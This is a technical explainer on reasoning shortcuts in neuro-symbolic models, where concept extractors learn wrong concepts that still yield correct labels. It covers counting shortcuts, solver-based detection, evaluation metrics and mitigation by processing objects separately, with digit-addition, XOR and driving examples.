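# Mitigating reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models: what each strategy rules out, what it costs and where it fails

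## What a reasoning shortcut is and what a mitigation has to change

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. One common design is the neuro-symbolic predictor, which has two parts. A neural network called the concept extractor maps an input, such as a photograph, to probabilities for a set of concepts, which are discrete, named properties like "pedestrian" or "red light". Fixed logical rules, called the knowledge (K), then turn the concepts into an answer, called the label. Engineers choose this design when answers must comply with traffic law or a safety constraint, and when someone may later want to know which facts an answer was based on.

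The training data for such a model usually consists of inputs and labels only. Concept labels, which annotate the concepts themselves, take a lot of work to produce because a person has to mark every property in each image. The concept extractor therefore receives all its feedback through the rules, and the loss is low if the concepts lead to the right label. But a wrong set of concepts may lead to the right label too. A model that has learned such a set has learned a reasoning shortcut.

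### The driving example

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, uses a simplified driving task as a running example. A car must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop or go, and its rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the trained network outputs "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. Because the rule joins the two concepts with "or", swapping them doesn't change the decision, and the car still stops and goes when it should. Its label accuracy is perfect on the training set and on any test set of the same kind. Adding images does not help, even if they cover every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the swapped concepts give the correct label on each one.

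The words "pedestrian" and "red light" in the rule only label two of the network's output positions, and nothing in training ties the position named "pedestrian" to people on the road. This is easy to overlook because programmers expect names in a logic program to have their ordinary meanings.

The error can lead to wrong decisions when the rules change. Suppose an ambulance uses the same concept extractor, with an added rule that in an emergency it may go through any light if there are no pedestrians. A person steps onto the road, the network outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on. Even under the original rules, the car's explanation is wrong, because it gives a red light as the reason for stopping when the image contains none. The error also undermines formal verification, in which engineers prove properties such as "the vehicle always stops for pedestrians".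 If the extractor's "pedestrian" concept doesn't correspond to actual pedestrians, the proof doesn't guarantee that the vehicle stops for them.

A shortcut is acceptable to someone who needs only accurate labels on data like the training data and under the same rules. Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that shortcuts harm neither label accuracy in that setting nor a model's compliance with its rules. Mitigation matters when someone wants to reuse the concepts, explain decisions with them, or verify claims stated in terms of them.

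### Three ways to train through rules

Here **c** is a vector of predicted concept values, and β is the function the knowledge defines from concept vectors to labels. With the concepts in the order (pedestrian, red light), β(1,0), β(0,1) and β(1,1) are all "stop", and β(0,0) is "go". A logical function like β has no useful gradient, so each neuro-symbolic method needs a differentiable substitute for it. Three methods appear repeatedly in experiments on shortcuts.

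DeepProbLog places a probabilistic logic layer on top of the network. For an input x, it computes the probability of a label y by adding up the probabilities of all concept vectors that imply that label:

p(y | x) = Σ p(**c** | x), summed over all **c** with β(**c**) = y.

The layer stays in place at test time. The Semantic Loss instead uses the same sum as a penalty, adding its negative logarithm to an ordinary classification loss. A neural layer predicts the label, so the rules are not used after training. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. They penalise the network according to how far its concepts fall short of satisfying the rules. At test time, they take the most probable concepts and choose the label that best satisfies the rules.

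These differences matter while the network is uncertain. Once it puts all its probability on one concept vector that implies the correct label, all three methods give it the lowest possible rule penalty. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* to prove that the three methods have the same deterministic shortcuts, meaning those in which the network is certain of its wrong concepts. Switching from one method to another will therefore not remove such a shortcut.

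### The definition, and two shortcuts in a digit task

Training maximises the label likelihood, the average of log p(y | x) over the training examples. The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues defines a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that maximises this likelihood on the training set but does not match the true concept distribution. Because a shortcut maximises the likelihood, it differs from ordinary underfitting. If a network has poor concepts and also fits the labels poorly, longer training or more examples may improve both. At a shortcut, the label loss is already at its minimum, so further training on it does not push the network towards different concepts.

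The vector **g** contains the true concepts behind an input. The concept map α takes **g** to the extractor's output, averaged over all inputs with those true concepts (say, all photographs with a pedestrian and no red light). The intended map is the identity, α(**g**) = **g**. A deterministic map sends each **g** to a single concept vector with probability one. Studying α lets us compare true and predicted concepts in a finite table, without considering the network's weights or the details of the images.

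The overview by Marconato and colleagues contains a task small enough to write that table out, which is the running example from here on. The inputs are pairs of handwritten digit images, the concepts are the two digits, and the label is their sum. The training data contains only two combinations: a 4 with a 5, labelled 9, and a 3 with a 2, labelled 5. The same network reads each image separately. Besides the intended solution, the following two maps fit the data perfectly.

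| | Intended map | Collapsing shortcut | One-to-one shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Image of 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Image of 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Image of 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum for (4,5) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum for (3,2) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A collapsing shortcut sends two or more true values to the same predicted value. Here the images of 2 and 5 both become 4, so the predicted concepts no longer distinguish them. A one-to-one shortcut gives each digit a distinct but wrong value, so relabelling the predictions correctly would recover every true digit. Both shortcuts fail when the digits appear in new pairs. For a 5 and a 3, whose sum is 8, the collapsing shortcut yields 4 + 1 = 5 and the one-to-one shortcut yields 6 + 1 = 7.

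### The count and its four levers

The combinations of true concepts that occur in the training data form its support, which in the running example is just (4,5) and (3,2). A deterministic concept map reaches the maximum of the label likelihood exactly when

β(α(**g**)) = β(**g**) for every **g** in the support.

The predicted concepts must imply the same label as the true ones on every combination of concepts that training covers. The number of deterministic optima is the number of maps α that meet this condition. The identity, which is not a shortcut, always meets it, so the number of deterministic shortcuts is one less.

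Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, gave the first such count, for an unrestricted network and data that covers every combination. In that case, the condition applies to each label separately. If n concept vectors imply a label, each can be mapped to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities for that label. The total is the product of these numbers over all labels. For the two-concept driving rule, three vectors imply "stop" and one implies "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 optima. One is the intended map and the other 26 are shortcuts, even though the training data has no gaps. The total is one only if every label follows from a single concept vector, which is rare in practice.

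The general count, with an arbitrary support, comes from the longer 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues and rests on some idealisations. Each input must determine its true concepts without ambiguity, the rules must assign exactly one label to each concept vector, and the model's list of concepts must be the right one. The count also concerns perfect optima. It covers what the labels permit, and which optimum a particular training run reaches is a separate, empirical question. (For tasks of realistic size, even computing the count takes special tools.)

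Its practical use is that it exposes four levers, and a mitigation has to move at least one of them.

The knowledge determines β, and therefore how strict the condition is. If the label for the two binary concepts were 2c₁ + c₂ instead of "c₁ or c₂", the four combinations would have the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each label would have only one possible explanation, so only the identity would satisfy the condition.

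The support determines how many times the condition has to hold. Suppose the running example gains two more pairs, (5,5) with sum 10 and (5,3) with sum 8. The pair (5,5) forces 5 to map to 5. The old pair (4,5) then fixes 4, the new pair (5,3) fixes 3, and (3,2) fixes 2, which leaves no shortcut on these digits. How much adding pairs helps depends on the rules. The driving task, for example, has 26 shortcuts even when it is fully covered.

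A mitigation can change the training objective by adding conditions that don't depend on the task label. For example, an extra loss term can require a second network to redraw each image from its predicted concepts. Under the collapsing shortcut, that network would have to turn the value 4 into a picture of a 2 for some images and a 5 for others, so the extra loss stays high. Concept labels also change the objective, by requiring α to return the true value wherever an annotation exists.

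Finally, the count includes only those α in the family of learnable maps, so it leaves out any map that the network cannot implement, however well that map would fit the labels. The running example already restricts this family. Its network processes one image at a time, so it has to treat every picture of a 4 alike, whichever digit appears beside it.

### Entangled and mixture shortcuts

Without that restriction, a further kind of shortcut becomes possible. In an entangled shortcut, the predicted value of one concept depends on the true value of another. The overview by Marconato and colleagues has a compact case: an image shows two bits, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. A network that processes both bits together can learn the map

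(0,0) → (0,0), (0,1) → (0,1), (1,0) → (0,1), (1,1) → (0,0).

The network always predicts 0 for the first bit and predicts 1 for the second exactly when the true bits differ. It has therefore computed the label itself and output it in place of a concept, and all four labels are correct. The same shortcut works for sums up to 9. For example, given the images of a 4 and a 5 together, a network can output 0 and 9.

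Entanglement and merging are separate properties, and a shortcut can have both. The XOR map above is entangled and merges concept vectors. The swap in the driving example is entangled because the "red light" output depends on whether there is a pedestrian, but it is one-to-one because all four combinations remain distinct.

All the shortcuts so far are deterministic. A mixture shortcut spreads its probability over several concept vectors that all imply the correct label. If the image contains a pedestrian and no red light, the network might give the pedestrian probability one and a red light probability one half. The vectors (1,0) and (1,1) then each get probability one half, both imply "stop", and DeepProbLog gives the label "stop" probability one. Marconato and colleagues prove in the longer 2023 paper that, for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, any weighted average of deterministic optima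 is also an optimum. In theory, two deterministic optima are therefore enough to produce infinitely many mixtures.

Real implementations cannot express all of these mixtures, because they usually predict each concept independently. In the running example, an equal mixture of the intended map and the one-to-one shortcut would split the probability for the pair (4,5) between (4,5) and (3,6), which both add up to 9. A network with independent outputs would have to give 4 and 3 half the probability each on the first image, and 5 and 6 half each on the second. It would then also give a quarter of the probability to (4,6), which sums to 10, and a quarter to (3,5), which sums to 8. These wrong sums raise the label loss, so the mixture is no longer an optimum.

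The count covers only deterministic maps, so a mitigation might bring the number of deterministic shortcuts to zero and still leave mixtures. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) identifies a condition, extremality, that excludes this. When the network divides its probability between two concept vectors whose most likely labels differ, no label may be as probable as the most probable label is when the network is certain of one vector. In other words, hedging between concepts that imply different answers must always make the model less confident in its answer.

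Digit addition under DeepProbLog satisfies the condition. The vector (0,1) implies the sum 1 and the vector (0,2) implies the sum 2, both with probability 1. If the network gives the first vector 60% and the second 40%, the sum 1 has probability 0.6 and the sum 2 has probability 0.4, both lower than the probability of 1 that each sum would have if the network put all its probability on the corresponding vector.

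In DeepProbLog, an optimal mixture gives probability only to concept vectors that imply the correct label, because probability on any other vector would lower the likelihood. Choosing one of those vectors for each true combination **g** therefore gives a deterministic map that also fits every label. If the identity is the only deterministic map that does, every choice must be **g** itself, so the mixture puts all its probability on the true concepts. This argument requires a network that can implement the deterministic maps being counted. Otherwise, their absence from the count does not rule out mixtures. Bortolotti and colleagues prove the result for a broader class that includes models with learned rules. If extremality holds and no deterministic shortcut exists, any model in this class that maximizes the likelihood has the intended concepts.

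Bortolotti and colleagues checked the assumption for DeepProbLog on digit addition, using all pairs of the 100 possible concept vectors with different sums, and found no violation. A model with a learned final layer in place of fixed rules satisfied the assumption for 95% of the pairs and missed it by at most 0.0014 in probability on the others. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, the assumption also holds for the Semantic Loss and for Logic Tensor Networks with the standard families of fuzzy operators. The guarantee no longer holds if the rules don't determine the label for some concept vectors. There may then be optimal mixtures that are not combinations of deterministic optima, and the count does not limit these.

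### Datasets and metrics

Most of the experimental evidence comes from four datasets. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to add two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and the training set covers all 100 ordered pairs. MNIST-EvenOdd is the same task with only 16 of the 100 pairs in training, eight of even digits and eight of odd digits. Because no training pair combines an even digit with an odd one, it resembles the running example on a larger scale. Kand-Logic uses pictures of simple geometric figures. The concepts are each figure's shape and colour, and the label depends on whether the pictures fit a logical pattern.

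The driving example comes from BDD-OIA, a dataset of frames from real driving videos. The full task has 21 binary concepts and four possible actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. The roughly 16,000 training frames have concept labels, which researchers can withhold during training and use afterwards to check what the network has learned.

Label accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut, so experiments also need to measure the concepts. Concept F1 scores the predicted concepts against the true ones by combining precision and recall. Both shortcuts in the table above predict every label correctly but get every digit wrong, so their concept F1 is 0. As a rule of thumb, Marconato and colleagues treat a concept F1 below 95% on MNIST-EvenOdd as a sign of a shortcut.

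Concept collapse is the share of possible concept values that the model never predicts. It equals 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible values and p is the number that the model predicts. If the four digits in the running example count as four values, the collapsing shortcut predicts three distinct values and has a collapse of 0.25. The one-to-one shortcut has a collapse of 0, as does the intended map, so low collapse does not rule out a shortcut.

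Both metrics require concept labels on the test data. Concept F1 can also mislead if predicted concept values are matched to true values before scoring. Bortolotti and colleagues use the best possible match for models with learned rules, which is reasonable because the concepts in those models have no fixed names. With fixed rules, the same matching would undo a one-to-one shortcut, and the model would score as if it had learned the right concepts.

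## Counting the shortcuts a task admits before training

Before training a model, an engineer can count the maps that fit every training label (the task's optimal maps) and check whether different data or rules would leave fewer of them.

### The running example by hand

In the running example one network reads both images, so a map α assigns one predicted digit to each of the four true digits. The pair (4,5) requires α(4) + α(5) = 9, which has ten solutions because α(4) can be any digit and determines α(5). The pair (3,2) requires α(3) + α(2) = 5, which has six solutions. The two pairs share no digits, so any solution for one can be combined with any solution for the other, giving 10 × 6 = 60 optimal maps. One is the intended map and the other 59 are shortcuts, of which 24 merge at least two digits and 35 are one-to-one.

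The figure of 60 covers only the digits that occur in training. The labels don't constrain how the network reads the six missing digits, such as 7, and including the ten options for each would raise the total to 60 million. Counts are comparable only if they treat unseen concepts in the same way.

Enlarging the support with either of the two extra pairs considered earlier cuts the count from 60 to 6. The pair (5,5) fixes α(5) and α(4), which leaves the six options for 3 and 2. The pair (5,3) links the two groups of digits, so choosing α(4) determines the other three values, and only six choices of α(4) keep them all between 0 and 9. Adding both pairs leaves only the identity.

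This result requires the same network to read both positions. Separate networks for the left and right images could read the two 5s as a 4 and a 6, and the four training pairs would still admit 48 optimal maps.

### Parity, where full data is not enough

Adding training data does not always remove shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues compare two tasks, predicting the sum of two bits and predicting their XOR. For the sum, the example (0,0) with label 0 forces the network to read a 0 as 0, and (1,1) with label 2 forces it to read a 1 as 1. XOR depends only on whether the bits differ, so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still predicts every label correctly. Even with all four combinations in the training set, both the correct map and this swapped one are optimal. If the network reads the two bits jointly instead of separately, there are 16 optimal maps.

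With three bits, flipping every bit changes the parity, so if a network reads each bit separately and in the same way, only the intended map gives the right parity. Such differences are easy to miss by inspection, and counting maps by hand soon becomes impractical. A task with k binary concepts has 2^k combinations and (2^k)^(2^k) maps between them, which is 256 maps for two concepts and about 17 million for three.

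### Counting with a solver

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced countrss, a program that comes with the benchmark suite rsbench. It translates the task into a logical formula whose solutions are the optimal maps, then passes the formula to a model counter, a solver that counts solutions without listing them one by one.

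The translation represents a map as a matrix of zeros and ones. For the driving task, the map that swaps pedestrians and red lights looks like this:

| | Predicted: red light | Predicted: no red light | Predicted: pedestrian | Predicted: no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True: no red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True: pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True: no pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

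The formula requires exactly one 1 in every row, because a deterministic map sends each true value to a single predicted value. It also requires each predicted concept to depend on only one true concept. For every combination in the support, countrss computes the predicted concepts from the matrix and requires the rules to turn them into the correct label. The swap meets all three conditions. A matrix that identifies red lights correctly but always outputs "no pedestrian" fails on an image with a pedestrian and no red light, because the rules would yield "go".

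Bortolotti and colleagues ran countrss on two formulas over three bits, AND and XOR. With all eight bit combinations in the training data, it found 6 optimal maps for AND and 24 for XOR, including the intended map in each case. The 6 maps are the possible orderings of the three bits, which countrss counts separately unless the user adds a condition to forbid reordering. XOR has four times as many because, for each ordering, the network can flip either no bits or any two. With a single training example, XOR has 192 optimal maps. AND has 48 if the example's label is 1, which only one combination produces, and 336 if the label is 0, which the other seven produce.

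For small tasks, countrss can count exactly. For larger ones, it uses an approximate counter, ApproxMC, whose estimate falls within a chosen relative tolerance of the true count with a chosen probability. This is precise enough to distinguish a task with dozens of shortcuts from one with millions, or to compare two versions of a training set. It is weaker evidence that a task has no shortcuts, because a probabilistic estimate of one doesn't prove that the identity is the only solution.

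The more serious restriction is that countrss assumes architectural disentanglement, meaning an extractor that processes each object separately. This assumption keeps the formula small. With 21 binary concepts, the matrix has 42 rows and 42 columns, whereas a map in which any predicted concept may depend on all the true ones needs an entry for each of about two million combinations of their values, far more than current solvers can handle. The count therefore leaves out entangled shortcuts, in which a prediction depends on several true concepts at once. A result of "identity only" doesn't apply to a network that reads the whole input together.

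### Searching for a single counterexample

Often the practical question is whether any shortcut exists, which can be answered without counting them. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this question as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions. In the running example the variables are α(4), α(5), α(3) and α(2), their possible values are the ten digits, and the conditions are the two sums. A task is free of shortcuts if the intended map is the only solution.

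Their procedure uses Answer Set Programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver finds every solution to a set of rules. It first checks that the intended map satisfies the conditions. If it doesn't, the rules or the task description contain a mistake. The procedure then excludes the intended map and runs the solver to find another solution. Any solution it finds is a shortcut that an engineer can inspect. If there is none, the intended map is unique among the maps searched.

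By default the search covers only one-to-one maps. Takemura and colleagues defend this as natural for classification, where each output should stand for one concept, but nothing in ordinary training prevents a network from merging concepts. Their own counts, from a version of the search with the restriction and one without, show how much it can hide:

| Task | Shortcuts among all maps | Shortcuts among one-to-one maps |
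|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of some pairs of digits from 0 to 4) | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| Kand-Logic, with fewer concepts | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

In MNIST-Half, the training sums fix the readings of 0 and 1, but only require the readings of 2 and 3 to add up to 5 and those of 2 and 4 to add up to 6. A network can satisfy them by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. The default search would find no shortcuts in this task, so anyone who relies on the procedure should run the unrestricted version. For Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA, Takemura and colleagues stopped the solver at 10,000 solutions and described the tasks with between two and eight invented examples instead of the training set. More examples can only remove solutions, so the real tasks may be less ambiguous than the table suggests.

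A quicker test is to exchange two concept values in a valid map and check whether the labels are still correct. If they are, the task has a shortcut. In the running example, exchanging 4 and 5 leaves the sum at 9, so the task has one. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts always passes this swap test, but a task can pass and still have shortcuts.

Their counterexample has three kinds of image, with true values 0, 1 and 2, and two rules. α(1) must be one more than α(0), and α(2) must be one more than α(1), counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. The intended map gives (0, 1, 2). Swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2), which breaks the first rule because 1 should be followed by 2. Every other swap, from any valid map, also breaks a rule. But moving all three values one or two steps round the circle gives (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1), and both satisfy the rules. The test misses these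 rotations because a swap moves only two values. The example also shows that linking all the concepts through shared rules, as the pair (5,3) does in the running example, does not always rule out shortcuts.

There is probably no quick test for shortcuts that always works. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of one-to-one shortcuts is coNP-complete. Checking a proposed shortcut is easy, but proving that none exists is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and no known algorithm does that efficiently in every case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. These are worst-case results. The search took about half a second or less on each of the eight benchmark tasks that Takemura and colleagues tried, though with small example sets and a cap on solutions.

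When the search finds a shortcut, Takemura and colleagues' repair procedure picks a concept that the shortcut gets wrong, adds a condition that fixes its correct value, and searches again. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of shortcuts. It is usually far smaller. In MNIST-EvenOdd, fixing two digits removed all 35 shortcuts. In BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix all 21 concepts, so the few examples in that test did not reduce the number of corrections needed. Finding the smallest sufficient set of corrections is NP-hard when the engineer must choose from a fixed list in which one correction may fix the values of several concepts. In practice each correction amounts to a concept label, and they also give bounds on how many labels a learner has to request.

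He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, prove that a task is learnable from finite data if its constraint problem has a unique solution. They assume a finite number of concept combinations, each with at least some minimum chance of appearing in the sample. If two solutions disagree, both have zero error on the labels, and more examples from the same distribution cannot distinguish them.

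### What a count leaves open

Every count requires the support, the set of true concept combinations that occur in the data, which a dataset without concept labels does not record. The designer of a synthetic dataset knows this set. For real images, an engineer has to assume it, but can find upper and lower bounds on the number of shortcuts by counting once with only the combinations that are certain to occur and once with all possible ones. If shortcuts remain when all possible combinations are included, collecting more images will not remove them.

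A count also doesn't show how likely training is to reach each shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the XOR of four bits, with a separate network for each bit. Over five runs, label accuracy averaged 99% and concept accuracy 51%, which they interpret as a sign that training favours neither the intended map nor the shortcut. The average is weak evidence for that, because a single run can also score about 50%. Flipping any even number of bits preserves the parity, so eight maps are optimal, and six of them flip exactly two bits, which gives a concept accuracy of about 50%.

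Marconato and colleagues report that in practice models often merge concepts into a few values. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the count alone would lead us to expect this, because 34 of the 35 shortcuts merge digits and a training process that chose among the shortcuts at random would almost always choose one that merges. In the running example most shortcuts are one-to-one, so a consistent tendency to merge would have to come from the network or the optimiser.

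The number of shortcuts also doesn't measure harm. Of the 59 shortcuts in the running example, 45 get all four digits wrong and 14 get two of them right. XOR has just one shortcut for a shared network, but that shortcut gets every bit wrong. The extended version of the paper by Takemura and colleagues therefore adds a second measure, the largest number of outputs on which two valid maps disagree, which is four in the running example and two for XOR. This measure still treats all errors alike. Confusing two types of obstacle may never matter to a car that has to stop for both, but confusing pedestrians with red lights matters as soon as the rules for red lights change. An engineer has to check which later uses of the concepts each shortcut would spoil.

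### Comparing several trained models

When there are no concept labels for testing a trained model, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several models to high label accuracy from different random starting points and checking whether they predict the same concepts. One way to measure agreement is to average the models' concept probabilities for an input and compute the entropy of the average, which measures how spread out it is. If two confident models both classify an image as a 4, the entropy is zero. If one classifies it as a 4 and the other as a 3, the average is split evenly and the entropy is one bit.

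If the task has no shortcuts, all models that fit the labels perfectly must predict the same concepts on the training distribution. So if two such models disagree, at least one has learned a shortcut. The concepts they disagree on can also show where the problem lies. For example, models trained on driving scenes might agree about green lights but differ about pedestrians and red lights. If the models don't fit the labels perfectly, disagreement may just be ordinary error.

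Agreement between models doesn't show that they learned the right concepts, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. For the XOR of two bits with a shared network, there are only two optimal maps. Even if each run were equally likely to learn either one, five models would all agree in one case out of 16, and half of those times they would agree on the wrong map. Real runs share an architecture, a training set and an optimiser, so if one learns a shortcut, the others are likely to learn it too, and adding more runs of the same kind may not expose it.

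A method called bears makes the comparison stricter by training an ensemble with an extra loss term that rewards its members for using different concepts while still predicting the labels. According to Marconato and colleagues, 5 to 10 members are enough in practice. If the members still agree, it is less likely that they do so only because training tends to favour the same solution. But the optimiser may have missed an alternative that exists, and only an exhaustive search of the possible maps can rule that out.

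## Processing each object separately

Counting maps or comparing trained models can reveal a shortcut but not remove it. Limiting the maps the network can represent can remove some shortcuts without concept labels or new rules. One such limit is architectural disentanglement, in which the network processes each object separately, as countrss assumes.

### Which maps the restriction excludes

A network that takes two digit images at once can output any of the 100 digit pairs for each of the 100 true pairs, which gives 100^100, or 10^200, possible maps. If one network processes the left image and another processes the right, each maps only ten digits to ten possible outputs, which leaves 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^20 maps. Using the same network for each image in turn leaves 10^10.

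A disentangled map has the form α(g₁, g₂) = (α₁(g₁), α₂(g₂)), and a shared reader also requires α₁ = α₂. The intended map is the identity, which has this form, so the restriction never excludes it. The restriction excludes a network that reads both digits correctly but outputs them in the wrong order, and one that always outputs 0 for the left digit and the whole sum for the right.

Disentanglement differs from the independent outputs that most implementations use. Independence concerns only the output probabilities, and each output may still depend on the whole input. A network with independent outputs can therefore put the sum in the right-hand position, which a disentangled network cannot do because it computes its right-hand output without the left image.

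The XOR of two bits shows how much the restriction removes. A network that sees both bits together can map each of the four combinations to either of the two with the same label, so there are 2⁴ = 16 optimal maps. A single network applied to each bit separately has only four possible maps. Two of them give every bit the same value, so they predict 0 for (0,1) and fail. The other two are the identity and the swap of 0 and 1. Sharing the network across bits cannot rule out the swap, and neither can any label-free loss, as a later section explains.

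Processing objects separately does not always separate concepts. In Kand-Logic, a network that processes one figure at a time cannot confuse the colours of two figures, but it still receives each figure's shape and colour together and can mix them up. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues say that disentanglement does not prevent all shortcuts on tasks with such figures.

### Why objects have to recur

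In the running example, sharing a reader removes nothing. The pairs (4,5) and (3,2) have no digit in common, so a shared reader can reproduce any output that a joint network gives for them. Both have 60 optimal maps. The difference appears when digits recur:

| Training pairs | Optimal maps, both images read together | Optimal maps, shared reader |
|---|---|---|
| (4,5) and (3,2) | 60 | 60 |
| The same, plus (4,2) with sum 6 | 420 | 6 |
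| The same, plus (5,5) with sum 10 | 3,780 | 1 |

A joint network can treat the pair (4,2) as new, even though both digits appeared in earlier pairs. It can map (4,2) to any of the seven digit pairs that add up to 6, so the count rises from 60 for the earlier pairs to 60 × 7 = 420.

A shared reader has to reuse its existing readings of 4 and 2. If it reads the 2 as t, the sums force it to read the 3 as 5 − t, the 4 as 6 − t and the 5 as 3 + t. These are all valid digits only when t is between 0 and 5, which gives six maps. The map with t = 2 is the intended one, and the other five are shortcuts. Two of the shortcuts merge digits and three are one-to-one. Adding the pair (5,5) requires 3 + t = 5, which leaves only the intended map.

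The full MNIST-Addition dataset pairs every digit with itself. The pair (c, c) has the sum 2c, so a network shared between the two images must read c as c. The identity is therefore the only optimal map. A joint network has about 5 × 10^78 optimal maps on the same data.

### How often training finds a shortcut

In their longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues measured how often training ends in a shortcut with and without disentanglement. They used MNIST-Addition and the XOR of three bits, and both training sets included every combination. In the XOR task, the network received the bits instead of images. For each method, they trained models from different random starting points until they had 30 with a label likelihood of at least 0.95, then checked the concepts those models had learned.

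| Share of near-optimal models with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, not disentangled | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST-Addition, not disentangled | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Both tasks, disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros match the counts of optimal maps. With three bits, a joint network has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 optimal maps, while a shared reader has only the intended one. Disentanglement leaves no shortcut in either task, so the experiment does not test whether training would favour the intended map if some shortcuts remained.

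Training seems to favor the intended concepts, but only weakly. Without disentanglement, about 17% of the Semantic Loss models learned the intended map for MNIST-Addition, whereas choosing at random among the 5 × 10^78 optimal maps would practically never find it.

Disentanglement is no longer sufficient when the training set contains only selected pairs. MNIST-EvenOdd never pairs a digit with itself, so the argument from doubles does not apply. The disentangled models that Marconato and colleagues trained on it still learned shortcuts with all three methods.

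### From label error to concept error

The counts apply to models that fit every label, but real models make some mistakes. In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) worked out what a small label error implies about the concepts when a shared reader processes k images, each drawn independently from the same distribution.

Their condition on the rules, which the overview calls k-unambiguity, concerns inputs in which all k objects have the same value. It requires that

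β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′.

A guarantee for every possible distribution needs this condition because the data might consist of a single image repeated k times. If the reader gets that image wrong, it makes the same mistake in every position, and the label can expose the mistake only if the condition holds. Addition satisfies the condition because k copies of c add up to kc, which is different for every c. The XOR of two bits does not, because (0,0) and (1,1) have the same label.

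Let the concept error be the probability that the reader misreads an image, and the label error the probability that the model predicts the wrong label. Wang and colleagues prove that if the rules are k-unambiguous, then as the label error approaches zero,

concept error ≤ constant × (label error)^(1/k).

If the rules are not k-unambiguous, the label error can be zero while the reader misreads every image.

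The exponent comes from cases where the reader makes the same mistake on all k images. Suppose a random image has probability e of being a 3 that the reader takes for a 5. With k independent images, this happens to all of them with probability e^k, and k-unambiguity guarantees that the label is then wrong. The label error is therefore at least e^k, so e is at most the k-th root of the label error. Ten digits allow 90 such confusions, and combining them for sums of two digits gives a concept error of at most √(90 × label error). A label error of 0.01% would then guarantee only that the concept error is below about 9.5%.

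This is far too pessimistic for addition, because misreading only one image also changes the sum. Wang and colleagues call rules 1-unambiguous if there is a position where changing the value while the others stay fixed always changes the label. They prove that when rules are both 1-unambiguous and k-unambiguous, the concept error is at most proportional to the label error, provided the label error is small. The product of several digits is not 1-unambiguous, because changing one factor has no effect if another is 0.

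Sums of two digits show why both properties are needed. If the concept error is r, the reader misreads exactly one of the two images with probability 2r(1 − r), and the sum is then wrong. A label error of 0.01% therefore means r is either below about 0.005% or above 99.99%. The bound of 9.5% rules out the high value, so the concepts are almost perfect. In the XOR of two bits, misreading exactly one bit also changes the label, but without k-unambiguity nothing rules out the high value, so the reader may flip every bit (r = 100%).

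The two properties also affect how much data is enough. In the theorem, the number of training examples that guarantees a concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε^k under k-unambiguity alone and as 1/ε when both properties hold. For a task with four images per input, halving the target error multiplies this number by about 16 in the first case and 2 in the second. Both results assume that some reader in the chosen class fits all the labels and that the class has limited complexity.

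The assumption that images are independent is the most likely to fail. Addition is k-unambiguous, yet the running example has 59 shortcuts. The theorem doesn't cover this example because independent draws from the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 would sometimes produce (4,4) or (5,3), which never appear in the training data. An engineer relying on the guarantee therefore has to check both the rules and how the dataset was assembled. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, extending the bound to networks that don't process objects separately remains an open problem.

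### When the objects must first be found

MNIST-Addition supplies each digit as a separate image. A dashcam frame is one image with an unknown number of pedestrians, cars and lights, so something has to locate them before a network can process each one separately. Hand-drawn bounding boxes would give their locations, but few datasets have them. Marconato and colleagues mention detectors such as YOLO and Fast R-CNN as a substitute and warn that these detectors can introduce noise.

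Such noise can damage the concepts as well as the labels. If a detector misses the only pedestrian in a frame labelled "stop", the concept extractor receives no image of the pedestrian and can fit the label only by predicting a false concept, such as a red light. Another problem is that some concepts describe the whole scene. BDD-OIA's "road clear" is true only if there is no obstacle anywhere, which cannot be determined from a single cropped object.

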